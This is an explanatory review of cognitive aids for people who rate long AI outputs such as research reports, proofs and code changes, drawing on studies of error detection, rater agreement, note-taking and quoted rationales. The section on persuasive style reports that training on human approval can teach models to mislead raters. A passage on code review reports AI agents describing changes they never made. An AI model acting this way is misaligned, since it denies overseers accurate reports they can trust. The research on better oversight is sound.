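# Cognitive aids for people who review long and complex AI outputs

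## What does rating a long AI output involve, and what aids are there?

A rater is a person who judges what an AI system produces, whether to train a model, score a benchmark or decide whether to use the output. A rater can keep a whole paragraph in mind, but few people can do the same with the research reports, mathematical proofs and code changes across many files that AI systems now also write. Cognitive aids are external tools that take over part of the rater's mental work, such as a checklist, a page of notes or a summary. Most are much older than AI, but some, such as a list of suspected errors written by a second AI, are recent.

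Reviewers may have to judge very large amounts of material. In the summer of 2026, a group at the Technion in Israel ran an open contest to prove formulas in number theory with the help of AI. Reviewers had to decide which of the 228 submissions were correct, and these contained 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026, *Ramanujan Challenge Results*).

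### Who rates AI outputs, and why

Much rating is done to train AI models. Raters judge or compare outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that if raters cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards the appearance of quality. For long reports, researchers try to guard against this with rules about how to read. Under the protocol in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators must read both reports in full before they compare them on any dimension. They are also cautioned that a longer report is not automatically better, and they may rate no more than 30 pairs a day.

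Other raters grade AI outputs for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading solutions. Expert grading is expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and people rate a sample to check whether it can be trusted. Ten PhD-level annotators rated such a sample for *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports.

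In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of open-source software judged 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes submitted for review. The rate at which the maintainers would have accepted the changes was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate of the automated tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

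The last reason to rate an output is to approve it before use, but this rating often does not happen. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% received no review. Of those reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones. In projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and people, the human-written ones went unreviewed more often (35%, against 29% of the AI-written ones). Among the reviewed pull requests in these projects, the human-written ones were more likely to have only human reviewers (25%, against 8%).

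Outside software, the rater is usually the user. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Roughly three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, for instance by looking at other sources online. These self-reports don't show how well people check.

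### Rating a research report

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of rating long AI outputs in unusual detail. In the study, experts, most of them computer scientists, judged AI reports that answered research questions. Each task consisted of one question and three reports from different systems.

The rater reads the first of three reports from start to finish and ticks any passage that does not address the question. The rater then scores, on a five-point scale, how fully the report covered what they expected. This requires recalling what a good answer would contain and whether the report contained it, perhaps many screens back. Next, the rater picks five to eight central claims, reads the evidence from the cited sources, and decides whether it supports each claim fully, partly or not at all. After doing the same for the other two reports,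 the rater ranks all three with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed.

One such comparison took 90 minutes on average. Experts who only read and ranked, without separate criteria, took 45 to 50 minutes. Even the slower procedure is a spot check, because a long report makes many more than eight claims.

Ranking also means weighing different kinds of flaws against each other, such as an unsupported claim in one report against a digression in another. Hwang and colleagues found that their experts did this differently. One expert's rankings followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations held up.

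### Rating a code change

Two observational studies show how developers review code, though neither focused on AI-written code. Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, watched ten developers at a software company think aloud through 34 reviews. The reviews lasted 19 minutes on average, and the longest took 75. Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers handle 25 changes ranging from 2 to 34,520 lines.

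Reviewers start by finding out who wrote the change and what problem it should solve, and they often leave the review tool to read the original request in an issue tracker. They also draw inferences from who the author is. One developer saw a colleague's name and concluded that the change would probably come with tests. Reviewers can infer much less from an AI agent's name, and the agent's description of the change may be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) documents descriptions that misstate the scope of a change or list changes that the agent never made. Serious mismatches were rare, at 1.7% of pull requests, but those pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge.

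Then the reviewer reads the code, though seldom straight from top to bottom when the change is large. Reviewers narrow the scope, split the change into chunks, or find the function that calls the others and follow the calls from there. They look up documentation or open the code in their own editor. Gonçalves and colleagues describe the core of the work as comparing a mental model of what the change does, which the reviewer builds while reading, with two others: the solution the reviewer expected and the one they would consider ideal.

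The review ends with a vote, and METR's form for it is typical of research settings. The maintainer accepts the change or requests revisions, gives the main reason for any revisions (the change does not work, it breaks other code, or its quality is poor), and records the time taken and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The human-written fixes for the same issues averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the outputs under review were relatively short.

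### Rating a proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which 30 expert referees graded 39 AI solutions to ten problems, with at least two referees on each. A solution could run to 12 pages.

The referee checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. This requires remembering assumptions from the first page, because a lemma near the end may depend on a condition that was dropped earlier without mention. When the proof cites a theorem, the referee has to find the paper and check that it contains the theorem. In this round, it sometimes did not. The referees also noticed that AI solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, so the amount of detail was a poor guide to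 where an error might be. Errors can also be in the detailed parts. One mathematician complains in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models bury a crucial mistake inside a tedious calculation.

A correct proof can still be slow to check. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof’s organisers, called the grading "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

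The referees chose between four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The boundary between minor and major revisions caused some doubt, so the organisers counted a revision as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician from the field to repair the gap without anybody reviewing the repair. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower the verdict on a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions.

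### Working memory and cognitive load

All three jobs depend on working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at once. Heander and colleagues recorded a clear example of its limits. A developer who was about to vote on a change remembered disliking something earlier in it and meaning to return to it, but could not remember what it was. The developer looked for it in the list of comments written so far, using the list as a cognitive aid.

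Cognitive load is how much of working memory a task takes up. Psychologists divide it into three kinds.

Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and grows with the number of things a person has to consider together. Suppose a function in one file returns a time in seconds and a function in another file treats it as milliseconds. Each file looks fine alone, so only a reviewer who has both in mind will see the error.

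Extraneous load is mental effort that goes into avoidable distractions and doesn't help the rater judge the output. For example, a rater may have to search a 60-page PDF for the sentence behind a citation and lose track of the report's argument while searching. Switching between a review tool, an issue tracker and a team chat has the same effect.

Germane load is the mental effort that contributes to understanding. In code review, it includes building a mental model of the change and asking how one would have solved the problem.

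An aid should therefore reduce extraneous load, and intrinsic load where it can, to free more working memory for the useful effort. But an aid can also make the job feel easier by removing some of that useful effort. A summary that lets a rater skip the difficult section of a proof lowers the load considerably, but the rater needed to read that section. Aids also add some load, since someone has to fill in the checklist or decide whether the AI's criticism is fair.

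### The families of aid

Notes and written reasons reduce how much a rater has to remember, since a rater who writes down a suspicion doesn't have to keep it in mind while reading the next twenty pages. Requiring a rationale with each verdict, either a written reason or a quoted passage, should also make raters turn vague impressions into claims they can test. Other people can use the rationales too. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three annotators compared each pair of AI reports, and an expert who re-examined a case could read their rationales.

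Raters can mark problems in the text so they don't have to find them again. A strict form of this is span annotation, where the rater marks the exact stretch of text that contains the error. Graders for *QEDBENCH* had to submit a copy of the solution with the errors marked, along with a score and a justification.

With a checklist, which can be very short, raters don't have to remember what to look for. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* recommends three quick checks before anyone reads the code closely: that the change is not empty, that the description is not suspiciously brief for the amount of code, and that the description contains no leftover template text. The grading page of *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, lists four categories of mistake for the grader to tick, next to a sample solution and the AI's answer.

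Dividing an output into parts is meant to reduce intrinsic load. In fine-grained rating, the rater judges an output sentence by sentence or claim by claim, and someone then adds up the verdicts. Jain and colleagues had people verify single sentences from AI responses, partly because reliable correct answers were easier to obtain for a sentence than for a whole response. *DRBench Pro* split the rating of 12 sampled reports into 3,695 questions, about 300 per report, each about whether the report contained a particular piece of required knowledge. Raters who judge parts separately may miss flaws that show only when the parts are compared, as in the example of seconds and milliseconds above.

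A summary should make it easier for a rater to see where each part of a long argument belongs, though it may leave out something the rater needs to check. The reviewers in the Ramanujan contest received AI-written summaries of the proof and the code, plus a comparison of the two that listed conflicts between them.

Critiques are written lists of suspected flaws in the output, usually produced by an AI. They do part of the rater's search for errors, more directly than any of the other aids. Jain and colleagues use the term "rater assistance" for AI help that points out flaws or automates part of the rating. Because a critique also gives the rater a judgment, it can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting the aid's verdict when it is wrong.

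Real tools combine aids from these families. In the grading interface for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of AI-written proofs with human verdicts, judges could comment on individual sentences and had to justify their verdict in writing. After several hundred proofs, the developers added automatic summaries. If judges become more accurate with such a tool, it is hard to know which aid caused the improvement.

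### Accuracy and agreement

Whether an aid has made raters more accurate depends on how accuracy is measured. For example, a report might contain 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and a rater might flag 8, of which 6 are wrong.

| | Wrong statements | Correct statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Rater does not flag | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the rater flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of correct items that the rater leaves alone, here 88 out of 90, or about 98%. Both measures are necessary because a rater who flags nothing has a specificity of 100% and is right about 90 of the 100 statements, but finds none of the errors.

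Computing either number requires knowing which statements are wrong, and nobody knows that in advance for a new proof or report. Many projects instead report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same verdict. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. If a second rater flags the same 8 statements as the first, the two agree on all 100, even though both missed the same 4 errors and flagged the same 2 correct statements.

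If a rater who makes no mistakes replaces the second rater and flags exactly the 10 wrong statements, the ratings improve, but agreement with the first rater falls to 94%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when raters always agree, drops from 1 to about 0.63.

Two raters are quite likely to miss some of the same errors. Both may tire in the same long calculation, or rely on a summary that omits the faulty step. A third person usually settles disagreements, as in *DRBench Pro* and *QEDBENCH*, but an error that both raters overlooked never reaches that person. The initial kappa of 0.84 in *DRBench Pro* shows that the annotators applied the labels consistently, but it does not measure how often they were right.

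Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time. Much of the disagreement involved ties, and the figure rises to 83% with half credit for cases in which only one expert declared a tie. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without saying where they came from. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them but judged the average change to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about how good a change must be to be accepted.

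## How much do reviewers miss without an aid, and why?

Researchers often measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors, called seeded errors, in a text or program and counting how many the reviewers report. The control group normally does ad hoc review, with no aid and no prescribed method. Few such experiments have used AI outputs, so most of the baseline data comes from reviews of scientific papers and code written by people.

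### How many seeded errors reviewers find

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) studied 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers over the course of the study. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. They randomly assigned reviewers to a control group or to one of two groups that received short training, either face to face or from a self-study package.

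Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They averaged 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. Individual reviewers differed a lot, and *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on scientific publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the 2.58 average. A reviewer one standard deviation above that average found only about half of the major errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below it found fewer than one.

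The reviewers were not rushing. Those with training spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper, and those without spent 108.5 minutes, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review.

The detection figures may be somewhat too low because some reviewers recommended rejection before they had identified every error, as Houghton notes. But reviewers who did not reject a paper had no such reason to stop early, and they found fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

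Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

Code reviewers have done better on small changes than on large ones. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed one small and two large changes to an open-source text editor. They had to look only for code that would not work correctly. They found 59% of the errors in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

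*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing AI outputs. Of the 38 students, academics and professional developers recruited, 35 finished. Each participant wrote one short program by hand, wrote another with the help of an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third task. The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Typical errors were a plus sign changed to a minus or a number that was off by one.

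| Study | Material | Seeded errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Medical papers, major errors | 29–33% |
| Houghton, on the same experiment | Medical papers, minor errors | 17–22% |
| Baum and colleagues | Code change with 31 visible lines | 59% |
| Baum and colleagues | Code changes with 233 and 490 visible lines | 35% |
| Oertel and colleagues | Short program, unseen | 67% |
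| Oertel and colleagues | Short program, made by the participant with AI | 80% |
| Oertel and colleagues | Short program, written by the participant | 89% |

These percentages depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted, so comparisons between studies are rough at best. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Baum and colleagues planted the same type of error, two swapped inputs to a function, in the small change and in one of the large ones. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change. When that large change was the first of the two large ones they reviewed, they caught one of its swaps only 36% of the time.

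Raters have usually not helped to make the output they review, so unseen code is the closest match to their work among the three conditions in Oertel and colleagues' study. Participants missed a third of the errors in unseen code, although the program was very short and they knew it contained errors. About 13% of the places they marked in it were false alarms, compared with 2% in their own code and 3% in code they had made with AI. Raters of long reports or large pull requests have a harder job, and nobody tells them whether the output contains errors.

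### How long experts take and how often they agree

For longer professional work, there are figures on time and agreement but not on missed errors. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. Experts in each occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more pieces of finished work. They ranked the work without being told which pieces came from a person and which from an AI.

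One comparison took more than an hour on average. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, about a quarter of the average 404 minutes that professionals said they would need to do the task themselves.

To calculate agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a score: 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts with scores H₁ and H₂ is

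1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so two opposite preferences count as 0, and a preference against a tie counts as 0.5. The average was 70.8%. Two experts who each tossed a coin would reach 50%.

Some of the disagreement may have been about style, layout and relevance, which the experts also judged and on which competent people can differ. Even so, the verdicts were unstable. When other experts re-rated work by the AI model GPT-5 that had lost to a person's, they put the AI's version ahead in about 23% of their ratings. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, raters have to compare outputs that are closer in quality, and one expert's verdict becomes a less reliable guide to what another would decide.

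### Memory limits

Baum and colleagues also tested whether people with more working memory find more errors. After the reviews, 45 of the participants took a test in which they had to remember a series of letters while solving an arithmetic problem after each one. The maximum score was 50.

The researchers distinguished errors visible in one place from "delocalized" errors, which require knowledge of several parts of the code. In the small change, for example, one piece of code defined a function that expected a column's old position first and its new position second, but another piece supplied the new position first.

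Participants with higher memory scores tended to find more delocalized errors, though the correlation was modest (Kendall's tau of 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1). For all other errors, it was practically zero (−0.01). The data suggested that a high memory score was necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized errors. The experiment included only six such errors, and the researchers could not rule out that some other trait explained the link.

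The result supports aids that reduce how much a reviewer has to remember, but only for some errors. In an AI research report, a delocalized error might be a number in the conclusion that contradicts a table 40 pages earlier. Notes or a tool that shows the two passages side by side could help with that. Such aids would help much less with errors contained in a single passage, and participants missed about three in five of those in the large code changes.

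Baum and colleagues tried one memory aid, which was to reorder the parts of a code change for the reviewer. They theorized that related parts should be next to each other, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember one part while reading unrelated code. For the two large changes, they compared orders that followed this principle with orders that violated it.

The median reviewer found 10.1 errors per hour with the theoretically better order and 7.0 with the worse one. The averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but only 50 finished, and they were spread over three comparisons. Participants noticed the order to some extent: 26 found the change shown in the worse order more complicated, while 13 found the other one more so. The experiment doesn't show whether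 a better order helps people find errors.

### Fatigue and skimming

Reviewers may find fewer errors in a long output because it overloads their memory or because they read it less carefully. If overload were the main reason, the share of errors found should have fallen most among people with low memory scores when they moved from the small change to the large ones. Baum and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no reliable sign of it.

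The evidence that effort declined was clearer. Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large review and 21 on the second, and the average number of errors they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. The researchers randomised which change came first, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. Another 37 people gave up during one of the two large reviews, and those who remained were probably more persistent than the average developer.

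Time spent was also the best predictor of how many errors a participant found. Each additional 15 minutes of reviewing was associated with about one more error found. Some of this may be because conscientious reviewers both take longer and notice more, so making a careless reviewer spend another 15 minutes might not have the same effect.

Raters have strong reasons to hurry, since thorough checking uses up much of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than a professional. When they added the time for an expert to review the result and redo it if it was not good enough, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Their calculation assumes that the expert recognises every result that needs redoing. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a better one would need fewer corrections, but an expert would still have to review its work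 to know whether it needed any.

Some people check AI-written code superficially even when they are responsible for it. Ten of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed admitted to this, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Participants took an average of about 15 minutes to produce a working program with the chatbot, compared with 25 without it. Screen recordings showed no obvious increase in testing or other checks, so participants did not seem to spend the saved time on verification.

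It is less clear that people neglect AI-written code in particular. Duma and colleagues found human participation in the review of only 16% of the AI-written pull requests they examined on GitHub. But in projects with pull requests from both AI agents and people, the figure was about 30% for the AI-written ones and 31% for the human-written ones.

In those projects, about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting problem, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes. Most of the other comments fell into a category that covered everything from detailed criticism to "looks good to me", so the study can't show how carefully anyone read the code. A maintainer may also read a change closely without commenting.

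An eye-tracking experiment suggests that people can pay more attention to code when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for the more complex code.

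The researchers measured thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between points, and this distance stayed about the same. They did not assess whether participants found more errors. Each file had only about 77 lines, and people who know a device is recording their eyes may read more carefully than they would at the end of a working day.

Skimming can cause false alarms as well as missed errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowd workers to check short AI-written hotel highlights against longer descriptions of the hotels. The workers had to mark any passage that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify from the description. Each worker judged eight highlights plus two attention checks with errors that should have been easy to see, such as a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River.

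Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, although they had good approval ratings from earlier jobs and would receive a bonus for passing. Experts then re-examined 60 of the passages workers marked and found no error in 32. False alarms were more common with the longer hotel descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

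Experts who rate research reports are probably more diligent than these workers, but they also have to search much longer sources. Linking each claim to the exact passage supporting it would remove most of that searching. To reduce skimming in general, an aid can require the rater to record something about every part of the output, which at least makes it harder to skip a part unnoticed. However, this takes time, and the aid cannot give the rater more of it.

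### Missing expertise

Even careful, well-rested readers miss some errors because they lack the relevant knowledge. Schroter and colleagues concluded that editors should be especially wary of relying on reviewers to detect errors about a study's context. A reviewer who doesn't know the earlier research may reread a paper several times without noticing that it misrepresents that research. Houghton points out that some of the BMJ's reviewers may not have been familiar with randomised trials, the type of study in all three papers.

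In the BMJ experiment, short training made reviewers only slightly better at finding errors. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, drew on ten studies of training for peer reviewers and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their own programming ability one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 37% less time per error. More years of professional experience, however, were associated with slightly slower performance.

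Knowing what the particular program should look like also mattered. When participants found an error, they said they had remembered the original code in 59% of cases if they had written it by hand and 34% if they had made it with the chatbot. Participants who had copied more of the AI's code and more of the task description were slower to find errors, which suggests that people learn less about a program when they do less of the thinking behind it.

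A rater seeing an output for the first time has no such memory. A sample solution or a list of facts that a good answer must contain could partly make up for this by giving the rater something to compare the output with. Notes and marks cannot supply knowledge that the rater never had. An AI-written critique might, but a rater without the expertise to find an error may also be unable to tell whether the critique is right.

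### Persuasive style

Reviewers can also miss an error because the text around it is convincing. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for raters to detect. This fits Jain and colleagues' warning that such training can reward the appearance of quality.

The models in that experiment are now old, and its raters had only a few minutes for each answer, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect when experts spend hours on a current model's output. But the same problem can arise with any model trained on the judgments of people who miss errors, and the detection rates above suggest that most raters do.

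Some aids could protect a rater from persuasive writing better than others. A summary may repeat a wrong conclusion in the same confident tone. Checking each claim against its source is more promising, because the rater then judges the evidence and has less reason to rely on its presentation in the output.

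## Does it help to take notes, mark passages or write down reasons?

Writing a note makes the reader decide what matters and put it into words, which can improve understanding even if the reader never looks at the note again. Jin and Webb call this the encoding function in *The effectiveness of note taking through exposure to L2 input*. Notes also store what the reader would otherwise forget.

Like notes, marked passages and written reasons can help in two ways. A rater who has to quote evidence for a verdict must first find it, and someone else can then use the quotation to check the verdict.

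### Taking notes and reading them again

Most of the evidence comes from students who listened to a lecture or read a text and then took a test. Researchers usually report the benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. With an effect size of 0.2, the average note-taker scores higher than about 58% of people who took no notes, and with 0.6, higher than about 73%.

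Writing notes without reviewing them has a small to modest benefit overall, according to *Note-taking and science inquiry in an open-ended learning environment* (Jiang, Clarke-Midura and colleagues, 2018). Some experiments found no benefit, and in others taking notes interfered with learning. Note-taking also uses working memory, because the writer has to hold a point in mind while choosing the words for it.

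The psychologist Keiichi Kobayashi examined the limits of the encoding effect in a 2005 meta-analysis. According to Jin and Webb, Kobayashi found that schoolchildren benefited more than university students, and that the benefit was larger when students had to recall something than when they only had to recognise it. Raters are adults who usually have the text in front of them, so both results suggest that the act of writing notes will help them less than it helped the average student in these experiments.

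The evidence for storage is stronger. Across 33 studies, students who took and reviewed notes learned substantially more than students who did neither. *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement* (Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes from earlier research that the main benefit of lecture notes comes from reviewing them. Raters who take notes should therefore reread them before giving a verdict, and a rating form can help by showing the notes next to the final question.

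Whether the rater types or writes by hand matters less. In the 24 studies that Flanigan and colleagues combined, students who typed took far more notes (an effect size of 0.92), but those who wrote by hand did somewhat better on tests and in courses (0.25). In an earlier meta-analysis, the advantage of handwriting disappeared when students reviewed their notes. A rater who consults the notes while working probably loses little by typing them, and can search them afterwards.

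Guidance on what to write down seems to help. In the 33 studies, students gained more from a framework for their notes, or from a copy of the teacher's notes, than from verbal instructions or training beforehand. In *Note-Taking Interventions for College Students*, Reed and Rimel found an average effect of 0.54 for teaching students how to take notes, though individual effects ranged from −0.35 to 2.11. The average combines tests of what students learned with ratings of their notes, so part of it may reflect better notes rather than more learning.

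For a long research report, a framework could be a table with a row for each central claim and columns for the page, the evidence and any doubts. Nobody in these experiments used such a table to look for errors, but it would store the information a rater needs to compare distant passages.

Making notes compulsory could do harm. Jin and Webb combined 21 studies of people learning through a second language and found that note-taking had an average benefit of 0.56. Only one of the studies compared compulsory with voluntary notes. It found that voluntary notes made little difference to listening comprehension and compulsory notes reduced it. This may not apply to raters, who can stop reading to write notes, because people listening to a lecture can't pause it.

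Jiang and colleagues studied a situation closer to rating, in which people can consult their notes while they work on the problem. Middle school students investigated scientific questions in a computer simulation with a digital notepad. Both taking notes and returning to them were associated with better performance. But the students chose how much to use the notepad, and more diligent students may have used it more. Earlier studies of similar software did not find this benefit. In one, students who took notes did no better than those who did not, and in another, frequent note-taking was associated with worse results.

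### Outlines and highlighting

Outlining takes more work than writing scattered notes, because the reader has to decide how the parts of a text fit together. When highlighting, the reader only chooses what to mark. Meta-analyses of outlining and highlighting compared people who just read a text with people who made their own outlines or highlights, and with people whose text already included them.

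| Aid | Effect on memory | Effect on comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Outline made by the reader | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Outline supplied with the text | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Highlighting by the reader | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Highlighting supplied with the text | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The figures for outlines come from *Effects of learner-generated outlining and instructor-provided outlining on learning from text* (Ponce, Mayer and Méndez, 2023). A supplied outline helped people remember a text about as much as one they made themselves, but it improved their comprehension much less, so making the outline seems to matter for understanding. This is a reason to be cautious about giving raters an AI-written outline, even a correct one, if they need to understand an argument well enough to find a gap in it.

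The figures for highlighting come from 85 comparisons in 36 articles published between 1938 and 2019. Readers' own highlighting improved memory, but its effect on comprehension was too small to count as a reliable improvement. Highlighting supplied by teachers or experimenters improved both, probably because they know better than students which passages are important.

Almost all of those readers used paper. In *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading*, Mason, Ronconi and colleagues randomly assigned 170 university students to highlight a text on screen, read it with highlights already added, or read it with no highlighting. On average, the three groups did equally well on every measure, including how accurately they judged their own understanding. Among the students who highlighted the text themselves, those who chose better passages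 also understood and applied it better, but this may be because good readers highlight well.

The kind of marks people make may matter more than whether they make any. Mason and colleagues describe an experiment in which students highlighted and annotated several digital texts on one topic. Marks made to monitor their own understanding or to evaluate the texts, for instance by noting sources and statistical evidence, predicted how well students understood and connected the texts, but marks that identified important information did not. Raters who highlight the claims they doubt are evaluating the report, while those who highlight its main points are identifying important information.

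Silvers and Kreiner showed in 1997 that students understood a text less well when someone had already highlighted unimportant passages in it, even when they were warned about the bad highlighting. Software that highlights parts of an AI output for a rater could cause the same problem if it highlights the wrong parts.

### Why learning is an imperfect guide to finding errors

Readers in these experiments normally read the texts to learn them and had no reason to look for mistakes. Someone who remembers a whole text gets full marks on a memory test even if half of the text is false. A rater can likewise remember an AI report perfectly and still believe a wrong claim in it.

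Memory also matters less when the text stays open on the screen, because raters can look up details again once they suspect an error. They need memory mainly for errors spread across the text, such as a conflict between two distant passages.

Comprehension tests are closer to reviewing, because a rater has to understand a proof to judge it. This favours outlines over highlighting, though neither can make up for a lack of expertise.

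Readers who make an outline may do better just because they spend longer with the text. The code reviewers who took longer also found more errors. But if a rater has a fixed hour, 15 minutes of outlining leave only 45 for reading and checking. To show whether outlining is worth the time, an experiment would have to give the same total time to readers who outline and readers who don't.

### Quoting a passage to support a verdict

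The evidence on rationales is more direct. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues) tested them with crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to an internet search. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the same experiments at greater length.

Workers read a description of what a person was looking for, such as information on adopting a dog. They then opened a web page and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". The standard version ended there, while the rationale version also required them to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their verdict. If the text didn't help, for example because the page was mainly pictures, they could enter a fixed sentence saying so, and they did in about 10% of cases.

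The researchers collected five judgments of each of 700 pages in every version of the task, more than 10,000 judgments in total. They compared these with existing verdicts by assessors for TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. To check that the pages had not changed too much since then, one researcher judged 200 of them without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with 95% of those verdicts.

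| Version of the task | Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of five workers by majority vote | Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Verdict with a quotation | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

All the figures in the table are based on verdicts reduced to relevant or not relevant. Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

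Requiring workers to give a quotation cut a single worker's error rate from 35% to 20%. The researchers ignored the content of the quotations when they calculated this, so the improvement came entirely from asking for them. The combined answers of three workers who gave quotations were almost 90% accurate, which is better than those of five workers who did not.

The extra time was small, at least for workers who were used to the task. Those who completed 20 or more judgments eventually averaged 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 without. They made up only 8% of the workers but produced about half of the judgments. Beginners needed longer, and the time fell more slowly in the rationale version. In an earlier project, other researchers had people highlight many words and phrases in film reviews to justify a verdict, which doubled the time they took. The extra time therefore depends a lot on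 how much evidence the rater must provide.

### Why quotations helped, and whether they would help experts

Workers may have thought harder because they had to justify themselves, but requiring a quotation also makes cheating harder. Someone paid per page can click "probably relevant" without reading anything, whereas inventing a plausible quotation takes about as much effort as doing the job. Workers who didn't have to give a quotation were right only 65% of the time on average, and calling every page relevant would have been right 54% of the time, which suggests that many of them were careless or confused.

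Kutlu and colleagues combined the workers' verdicts by majority vote and by a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable. With five workers, the statistical method raised accuracy from 84% to 86% in the standard version but made no difference in the rationale version, probably because there were fewer bad workers to discount.

Some workers may have chosen to leave. Both versions paid 5 cents per page, so people who found quoting tedious could move on to other work. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Using the 43% of the data that they still had, they checked whether the rationale version had attracted a larger share of experienced workers, and found similar proportions in both versions. Experienced and inexperienced workers were both more accurate when they had to quote.

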